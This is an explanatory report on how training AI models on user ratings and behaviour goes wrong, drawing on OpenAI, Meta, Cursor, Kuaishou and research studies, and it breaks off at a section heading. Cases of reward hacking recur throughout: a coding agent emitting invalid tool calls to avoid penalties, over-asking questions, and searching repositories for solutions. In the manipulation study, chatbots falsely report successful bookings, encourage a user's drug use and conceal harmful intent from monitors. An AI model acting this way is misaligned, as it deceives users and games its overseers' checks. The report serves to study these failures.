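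OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps only if people come to regret being flattered, and there is some evidence that they don't. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, summarises the experiments on sycophantic advice mentioned earlier, as since published in *Science*. Among 2,405 participants, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Four OpenAI employees told the Times that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version that the company later withdrew. Counting returning users would therefore also have favoured releasing it. A better check would be to ask people a month later whether they had followed the advice and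 how it had turned out.

### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of the ratings from the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, came closer to isolating that effect by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight users' reactions had. It used the heart that Meta AI users can add to a message, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. If the share of a new user's first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

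Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples from real conversations, selected so that 10% had a heart. They trained a small Llama model on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then used the model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the changes in how often messages received hearts in Meta's live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

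Meta could therefore predict quite accurately, before a release, whether a new version would receive more hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on this score, so the correlation can't show how far to trust the score once a model is trained to raise it.

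To find out, the researchers trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward model at 0.7 and a safety reward model at 0.3, both built from expert annotators' judgements, but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
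| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score fell by about 5% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The weight on helpfulness never changed, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54% in the last version, the kind of dilution OpenAI described.

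The last row of the table shows reward hacking. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be especially receptive to warmth and especially easy to harm with it.

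Han and colleagues still recommend using the score to decide which versions to release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and instruction following. They warn that relying on the score alone would put too much weight on a positive tone. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness. This minimum requirement would prevent predicted hearts from compensating for an unhelpful answer, as they can in a weighted sum. The researchers did not test this version.

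### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI applied the idea of a minimum requirement to releases. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also said that it would

- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add a sycophancy evaluation to its launch process, and improve its other offline tests and its A/B tests;
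- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

To train GPT-5, its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If the scorer used in training misses some kinds of sycophancy and the tests miss them too, these figures will be too favourable.

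The new signal resembles Shapira and colleagues' proposal to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with 60% of raters, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the bias and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. Such agreement is hard to detect reliably because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and training will teach the model to agree in whatever ways the detector misses.

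OpenAI kept learning from users' preferences. The GPT-5 system included a router that chose which model answered each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on which responses users preferred, when they switched models, and how often answers were correct. The company also consulted more experts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with over 170 mental-health specialists on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that this had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

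OpenAI now checks for harm as well as approval in its live tests. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers a model released in May 2026, describes simulated long conversations that test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, followed by a safety review during the live experiments. The review found no increase in undesirable responses. These checks address a weakness of the 2025 A/B test, which had no measure that could have gone down when the flattery increased. By September 2026, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before its own staff used it. The company listed this evaluation among its measures for securing GPT-6 Astra.

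Other evidence about models in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes an outside study at Stanford that tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic compared two of its own models while the Stanford study followed a long-term trend, so one improved release doesn't show that models in general are becoming less sycophantic.

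There is also still commercial pressure to seek users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality, so each person's preference applies only to their own conversations. That is reasonable for warmth, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the model corrects a false belief.

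### What ratings reveal that tests miss

The public had approved of the update, but it also exposed the update's main fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe vocal users complaining at once about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's offline tests had missed this behaviour, which became obvious over a weekend of public use. Unlike thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, these complaints described the fault and gave examples that anyone could check.

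Public feedback did not expose everything, however. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so a fault that grows slightly with each update can become part of the baseline for judging the next.

Developers also have good reason to listen to users about what they want. As Han and colleagues point out, expert annotators follow guidelines that may not match users' priorities. Users will notice if a model lectures them or refuses harmless requests, but an annotator whose guidelines reward caution may mark the same answers as correct. The complaints that GPT-5 was cold may have come partly from a wish for flattery and partly from a real fault, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which of the two prompted it. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down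 as a useful sign that something went wrong.

Developers can use user reports to choose what to test, then check the facts by other means. OpenAI now collects conversations in which users reported a factual error and tests new models on them. A separate model with web access then checks each claim in the new answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on these conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but only 3% fewer of its answers contained an error because it made more claims per answer. This approach puts little weight on any one user's judgement, since a mistaken report only adds an unnecessary test. However, it misses errors that users don't notice, and people rarely report an answer that wrongly agrees with them.

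## Training on what users do: a coding assistant updated every five hours

Users in Meta's study gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, and giving a thumbs-up is also an extra step. Programmers who use an AI assistant give feedback as they work, by keeping some of its code and deleting the rest. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains models on this behaviour.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

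Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to the code and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turned acceptances and rejections into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

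0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. The 25% comes from the same formula as the threshold for acting on a correction, h / (b + h), with a gain of 0.75 and a harm of 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

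Another approach is to filter the model's suggestions without changing the model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to produce fewer bad suggestions.

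The company reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would have accepted 30 out of 100 and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept 30 and reject 49. The improvement is therefore mostly that users see fewer unwanted suggestions.

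Acceptance is good evidence here because the model predicts what the programmer wants to type next. The programmer knows that best and can usually judge a short suggestion at a glance, but is less reliable at judging whether 200 lines of unfamiliar code are correct.

### The five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, writes code on that scale. Given a request such as "find out why this job keeps failing", it reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many steps. Cursor first trains Composer on simulated tasks. In March 2026 the company announced that it was also training the model on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this method real-time reinforcement learning in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

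In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. If the new version shows no significant regression in a set of tests, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and starts collecting responses again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

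In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users spent waiting fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. For example, if the change is relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would persist after.

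*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes similar measurements that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. Cursor checks what fraction of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to another feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. Composer's training probably rewards much the same behaviour, although Cursor hasn't published the full reward. If so, the first two A/B results show that training increased the behaviour it rewarded, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better.

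### Why Cursor trusts live use

Jackson and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. A simulated user may be too patient or explain requests too clearly, and a model trained with one will learn to suit people unlike its actual users. Live training removes this source of error because the users are real.

The speed of the cycle matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on data from the current model. If an early version often rewrote whole files and users objected, a few rounds of training would correct this. If the company kept training on the old complaints after that, it could push the model towards edits that were too small. Ye and Benton's expert critiques went out of date in a similar way once the stories had improved.

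User feedback is noisy even when it is fresh. By the usual statistical standards, a team would need roughly 7,500 independent edits in each group to detect a rise from 80% to 82% in the share that persist, and about 750,000 to detect a rise from 80% to 80.2%. Cursor has enough users to average out random noise, but averaging does not remove mistakes that most users share.

### Tests between feedback and release

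Cursor's main test suite, CursorBench, checks models without relying on the latest users' reactions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks come from the company's own engineers. Software traces code the engineers have committed back to the request that produced it, which provides a realistic task and a known solution. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Other tests check how a model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

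These engineers know their own code well, so the suite may catch faults that customers would miss. But its reference solutions are also code that somebody kept, and they may contain faults the engineers overlooked.

When releases are frequent, testing each version only against the one before can also miss a slow decline. A release every five hours would mean 144 in a 30-day month. If each made some quality 0.1% worse, no single test would be likely to detect the change, yet after a month that quality would be about 13% lower. Comparing each new version with a fixed one from months earlier would make such a decline easier to detect.

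Models can also learn to cheat on tests. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a written version of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that searched a project's saved history for the finished solution or looked for copies of it online. For public benchmarks, Cursor can remove the history before a test and restrict which websites the agent may visit. But programmers use project history and the web in their work, so these restrictions make the test less realistic.

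Jain reports that experiments on live traffic also catch faults that CursorBench misses, such as code that an automatic grader marks as correct but that is worse for a developer to work with. Cursor looks for agreement among several measures instead of relying on one, which helps most when the measures have different weaknesses. The persistence of edits and the tone of the user's next message share a weakness, since both depend on what the user has noticed.

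### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so when the model was likely to fail a task, it could avoid a penalty by writing an invalid call.

To see why training would encourage this, suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call, which is discarded, effectively scores 0. Each penalty for an honest failure makes honest attempts less likely and the alternatives more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples. In this example, a broken call would then also score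 −1, making the honest attempt the better choice. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the behaviour.

The second case was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula.

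The Tab model's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer loses little when a suggestion fails to appear. But someone who has asked Composer for a change is waiting for it, and a small penalty for each question would be one way to account for that. Suppose a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question −0.3. An edit with a 40% chance of success averages −0.2, which is better than the −0.3 for only asking a question, so the model should make the edit at once. But if a question would raise the chance to 90%, asking and then editing averages −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the model should ask first. The model can learn this only if training gives the question credit for the edit that follows.

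### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model could exploit any part of the system that collects and interprets data. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so in the paper's view each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw in the system.

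This argument has some merit. Someone who asks for a bug fix and gets a broken command will probably complain or try another model, but a simulation with a faulty scoring rule has no real user to object.

But Cursor's examples support a weaker claim. Users must have seen the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the users' annoyance never affected the reward. Users who were asked too many questions didn't correct the model either, since the reward kept lowering the editing rate until Cursor's staff intervened. Monitoring works in simulation too. During Composer 2's simulated training, the research team noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using no tools except the terminal, and added rewards to correct this.

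Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Live users make cheating harder to sustain when they see the fault and respond to it, and the company records their response somewhere other than in the reward the model is exploiting. This gives little reassurance about faults that users don't see.

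### When a kept edit is poor evidence

A programmer may keep an edit without reading it carefully. Changkun, a programmer who has written about using Cursor, argues that such tools often move the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it, which makes attention the scarce resource. A busy user is likely to check a smaller share of the code when an agent produces more of it.

Suppose 80% of Composer's edits are good, and good edits persist 90% of the time. If the bad ones have obvious faults and persist only 30% of the time, good edits are three times as likely to persist (a likelihood ratio of 3), and an edit that persists has a 92% chance of being good. If the faults are hidden, such as a security hole or a calculation that fails only in leap years, bad edits may persist as often as good ones. In that case, the probability that a persisting edit is good stays at 80%, however long the company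 collects data.

The timing of feedback makes this worse. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may take months to be discovered. Checking again after a longer interval would catch more faults, but the data would come from a model that Cursor had since replaced many times.

Training could even favour hidden faults over visible ones. If an edit suppressed every error and let the program keep running, the user would have no error message to paste into the chat and might keep the code, whereas an edit that failed visibly would draw a complaint. Cursor hasn't reported this behaviour in Composer, but the signals it describes would reward it.

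Deletion can also make good code look bad. People remove good code because a plan changed, or rewrite it to match their own style. Some of this is random and averages out in a large enough sample, but a team with an unusual style will consistently rewrite correct code. Cursor is considering versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would let such a team's habits shape its own model without affecting everyone else's.

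The company expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks. If users return only every few hours, they will respond less often, but they will be judging a finished result instead of one edit. That should help with faults that show up when the program runs, but it may not help with other faults, because a larger result takes longer to check.

Users' behaviour can guide training without going directly into the reward. Robinson describes an outer loop, in which feedback and A/B tests tell Cursor what to test and what kinds of training problem to create, and an inner loop that trains the model on those problems. One kind of problem removes a feature from a working program and rewards the model when its replacement passes the original tests. As with the error reports that OpenAI turns into tests, a mistaken complaint then only wastes some effort. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about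 a model the company released with SpaceXAI in August 2026, describes training on model-generated data and simulated tasks. It doesn't mention real-time reinforcement learning, though Cursor may still use it.

### Direct signals against a reward model

Cursor hasn't published a comparison between learning directly from users' behaviour and learning from a model that predicts it. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, published one for its recommender system in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

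The direct signal came mainly from viewing time. People spend longer on longer videos, so the system compared each viewing with the same person's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watched a one-minute clip for longer than in 85% of those past viewings, it scored 0.85. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch received a reward of 1, those the user had marked with "dislike" received −1, and the system ignored the rest. The alternative was a reward model that combined several predicted reactions. The table shows changes in the main Kuaishou app compared with the previous recommender.

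| Measure | Reward model | Direct signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Direct signals did slightly better on time in the app, which the team treats as its most important measure, and much worse on likes, follows and comments. The team attributes this to each reward improving what it measured. Every measure in the table is a form of engagement, so the experiment can't show which method recommended videos that people were glad to have watched. It also doesn't support the team's statement that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking, because viewing time is itself a stand-in for what users value, and a recommender can raise it with videos that people find hard to stop watching.

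An earlier experiment in the report better supports Cursor's case for fresh data. The team trained one version only on reactions to an older system's video recommendations, and another on about the same amount of data, but with reactions to the new system's own recommendations in the mix. In the main app, the first version lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%, while the second raised them by 0.7% and 6.4%.

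The report also records a harm that the reward didn't measure. When OneRec-V2 handled all of a test group's requests, views of "cold-start" videos (those with little or no viewing history) fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. The new system also had a different design, so the reward may not be the only cause. Viewers had little reason to complain about videos they never saw, and the people who made those videos had no say in the reward. The team found the problem because it counted those views separately.

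### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States work under much tighter rules. Current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a maker propose future updates when it applies to sell a device. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). A company in Cursor's position would have to specify its retraining and tests beforehand, and might need fresh approval to rewrite a reward after finding a loophole. This would delay fixes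 as well as harmful updates, but the caution is easier to justify for a device that looks for tumours, because a patient can't undo a missed diagnosis the way a programmer can undo an edit. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had such a plan.

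## Models that learn to manipulate the people who rate them

Programmers sometimes keep faulty code because they can't see the fault. Training a chatbot on users' ratings adds another difficulty, because what the chatbot tells users affects how they rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that models trained this way can learn to lie, to encourage drug use and to save their worst advice for the people most likely to welcome it. Earlier research on language models had documented only fairly mild sycophancy, according to a workshop version of the study, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*.

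### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these examples, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

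| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a problem such as gambling, violence or theft | Approving of what the user wants to do | To encourage it, and even advise on how to do it |
| Booking: a user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking software always fails | Not mentioning the failure, which the user can't see | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
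| Advice: an undecided user asks about trying something risky, such as smoking | The user goes ahead, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation higher | To leave out the risks |
| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreeing with the opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks for reassurance about selling her pharmacy's medicine to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and tells her how to avoid being noticed. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned to behave harmfully.

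These first experiments assumed that every user would reward the harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the failure, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would prefer an honest warning.

### Two users in a hundred

The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rated approving replies highly, while the others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. Each user had a short profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

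Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It treated the susceptible users almost as badly as when they made up a much larger share.

The researchers also presented two versions of the same man to a model trained with 10% susceptible users. In both versions, he had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he could barely stay awake. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model praised his three days off the drug and warned him about relapsing.

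The model learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In further tests, half the users were susceptible and the researchers varied the clues. When the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. When both groups began with identical messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by their later replies, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

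An example with invented numbers shows how strong the clues about a user must be. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. The reply then raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is susceptible is above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue that is ten times as common among them as among other users raises that probability to 17%. Two independent clues of that strength raise it to 67%, which is enough. In real use, a long conversation or a stored memory can contain many weak clues.

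A shorter post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If a product has 100 million conversations a day and users rate one in a thousand, a susceptible 2% of users would still supply 2,000 rated conversations daily.

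### Harm that an average hides

Suppose a company scores its chatbot's safety from 0 to 100 for each of 100 users, and every score starts at 95. After training, 98 of the scores are still 95, but two have dropped to 5. The average falls only to 93.2. If training also raises the other 98 scores to 97, the average rises to 95.2 and the new version looks like an improvement. Users' own ratings don't reveal the problem either, because the two people at risk like the harmful replies.

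A standard test may not include anyone like those two people. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the model is given a quiz question and told that the user believes a particular answer. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often showed little change.

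Adding a susceptible user's profile to the test questions would probably expose the problem, as one of the researchers suggested in reply to a reader. But a developer would need to know which clue to add, and a test that described the user as gullible could miss a model that had learned to respond to the colour red. A developer who reads conversations from actual use doesn't need to know the clue. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one with a susceptible user, though the developer must still recognise the harm.

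### Safety training and a judge

The researchers expected simple remedies to prevent most of this. They first mixed two public collections of safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in some settings. In the therapy setting, they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without making it much safer for susceptible users. The safety examples probably looked more like the tests than like those users' conversations, so the model could learn to behave well on the tests and badly with those users.

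Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filter harmful conversations out of the thumbs-up examples before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably better than the rest.

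In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. For example, three replies with harm scores of 1, 1.5 and 2 might all pass the filter and get user ratings of 5, 6 and 7. From these, the model learns that more approval earns a higher rating, and it can then take approval well beyond any example it has seen. By the end of training, the judge rejected almost every therapy conversation. A rejection rate that keeps climbing is at least a clear signal to stop training, and the same judge could block most of these replies before they reached users.

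In the other two settings, the judge often failed to recognise the harm, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began steering people away from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and that a shorter film might be a better start. In one respect the filter made matters worse, because a user who gives up on the festival may never learn that the software failed, whereas a user with a false confirmation will eventually find out.

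Carroll compares blocking one kind of manipulation to whack-a-mole, because the incentive for other kinds remains. In the booking setting, a developer could change the incentive by checking the software's error log and rewarding the assistant for reporting failures, but the therapy setting has no comparable record to check.

An audience member asked whether a model could identify susceptible users so that training could leave out their feedback. Carroll thought the idea worth considering but had no result to report. Leaving out their feedback would also discard their justified complaints, much as BlenderBot's filters could discard good feedback from people who disagreed with the system. Developers could also collect ratings from people the model knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues note that this usually makes paid annotators harder to target individually, although a model can still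 exploit weaknesses that most people share.

The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to its behaviour. When the researchers asked for private reasoning before each answer, the model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. A monitor that looked only for openly stated bad intentions would miss most such cases.

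### Feedback that becomes less reliable during training

The calculations for experts and malicious users depended on a team being able to measure each person's reliability and then use that measurement, but in this study, training the model made the raters less reliable.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when an assistant reports a successful booking and 10% of the time when it reports a failure. If the assistant tells the truth, a thumbs-up is nine times as likely after a real booking as after a failed one. If 80% of attempts succeed, a thumbs-up then raises the probability that the booking exists from 80% to 97%. Once the assistant has learned to claim success every time, users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time whether or not the booking exists, so a thumbs-up leaves the probability at 80%.

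The users in this example rate as they did before. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish their finding, which they call "feedback gaming", from tampering, a term they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as changes in their values. Their models mostly exploited errors that users were already prone to make. A reliability figure from before training describes users' judgements of the old model's replies, but the new model produces more of the replies that users misjudge.

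A team therefore has to measure reliability again for each new version, using something the model can't influence, such as the airline's record of a booking. A good initial result can also make later ratings less reliable, because the team will give ratings more weight and training will reinforce their mistakes more strongly. Choosing the version with the highest ratings makes this worse. Williams and colleagues chose that way because they expect companies to do the same.

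### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. Real booking software doesn't fail every time, and risky choices don't reliably lead to happier users. They argue that their conclusion holds as long as a small minority of real people reward harmful replies. This supports the claim that targeting can happen but gives little indication of how often it would. The study can't show whether real users' clues are clear enough, or whether a company's other reward signals would outweigh the ratings.

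For evidence from real people, the researchers relied on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People in that study had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, and training appeared to make the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. That support has since weakened, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (a co-lead of the simulated study) found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task, the model answered questions about stories, but the code had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good.

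When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the original settings, without human judges. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests. Their result points to a limit of the simulated study, in which the booking assistant could never earn a high score by being right. A model that can do so gains less from misleading people. If the booking software usually worked, lying would still raise the assistant's score when the software failed, but training would include fewer failures.

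In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues used reactions from real users. They compared the results by kind of conversation, not by kind of user, so they could not have detected a model that targeted certain users. They also tried filtering out feedback that taught their reward model to penalise justified refusals, but this helped only marginally.

Real conversations include the kind of user the simulation assumed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude's replies carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Here too, averages hid large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried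 at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions. For conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of use, the figure was under 1%.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Users can therefore rate down harm they recognise, but by then some have already sent a message or ended a relationship.

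These ratings don't show that training caused the behaviour or that Claude was targeting anyone. To see what training might encourage, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and chose among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. This reward model would therefore not have amplified the problem, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, but it would not have corrected it either.

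## Learning from one user for months: what reactions can and cannot tell

A company with millions of users can average out some of the noise in their feedback, but a model on one person's phone gets feedback only from that person, who may politely thank it for work that went wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this situation in 127 runs of up to a year. In each run, a small language model worked on tasks by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. None of the simulated users was malicious, so the harm in these experiments came from honest reactions.

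### One day, one night and five judges

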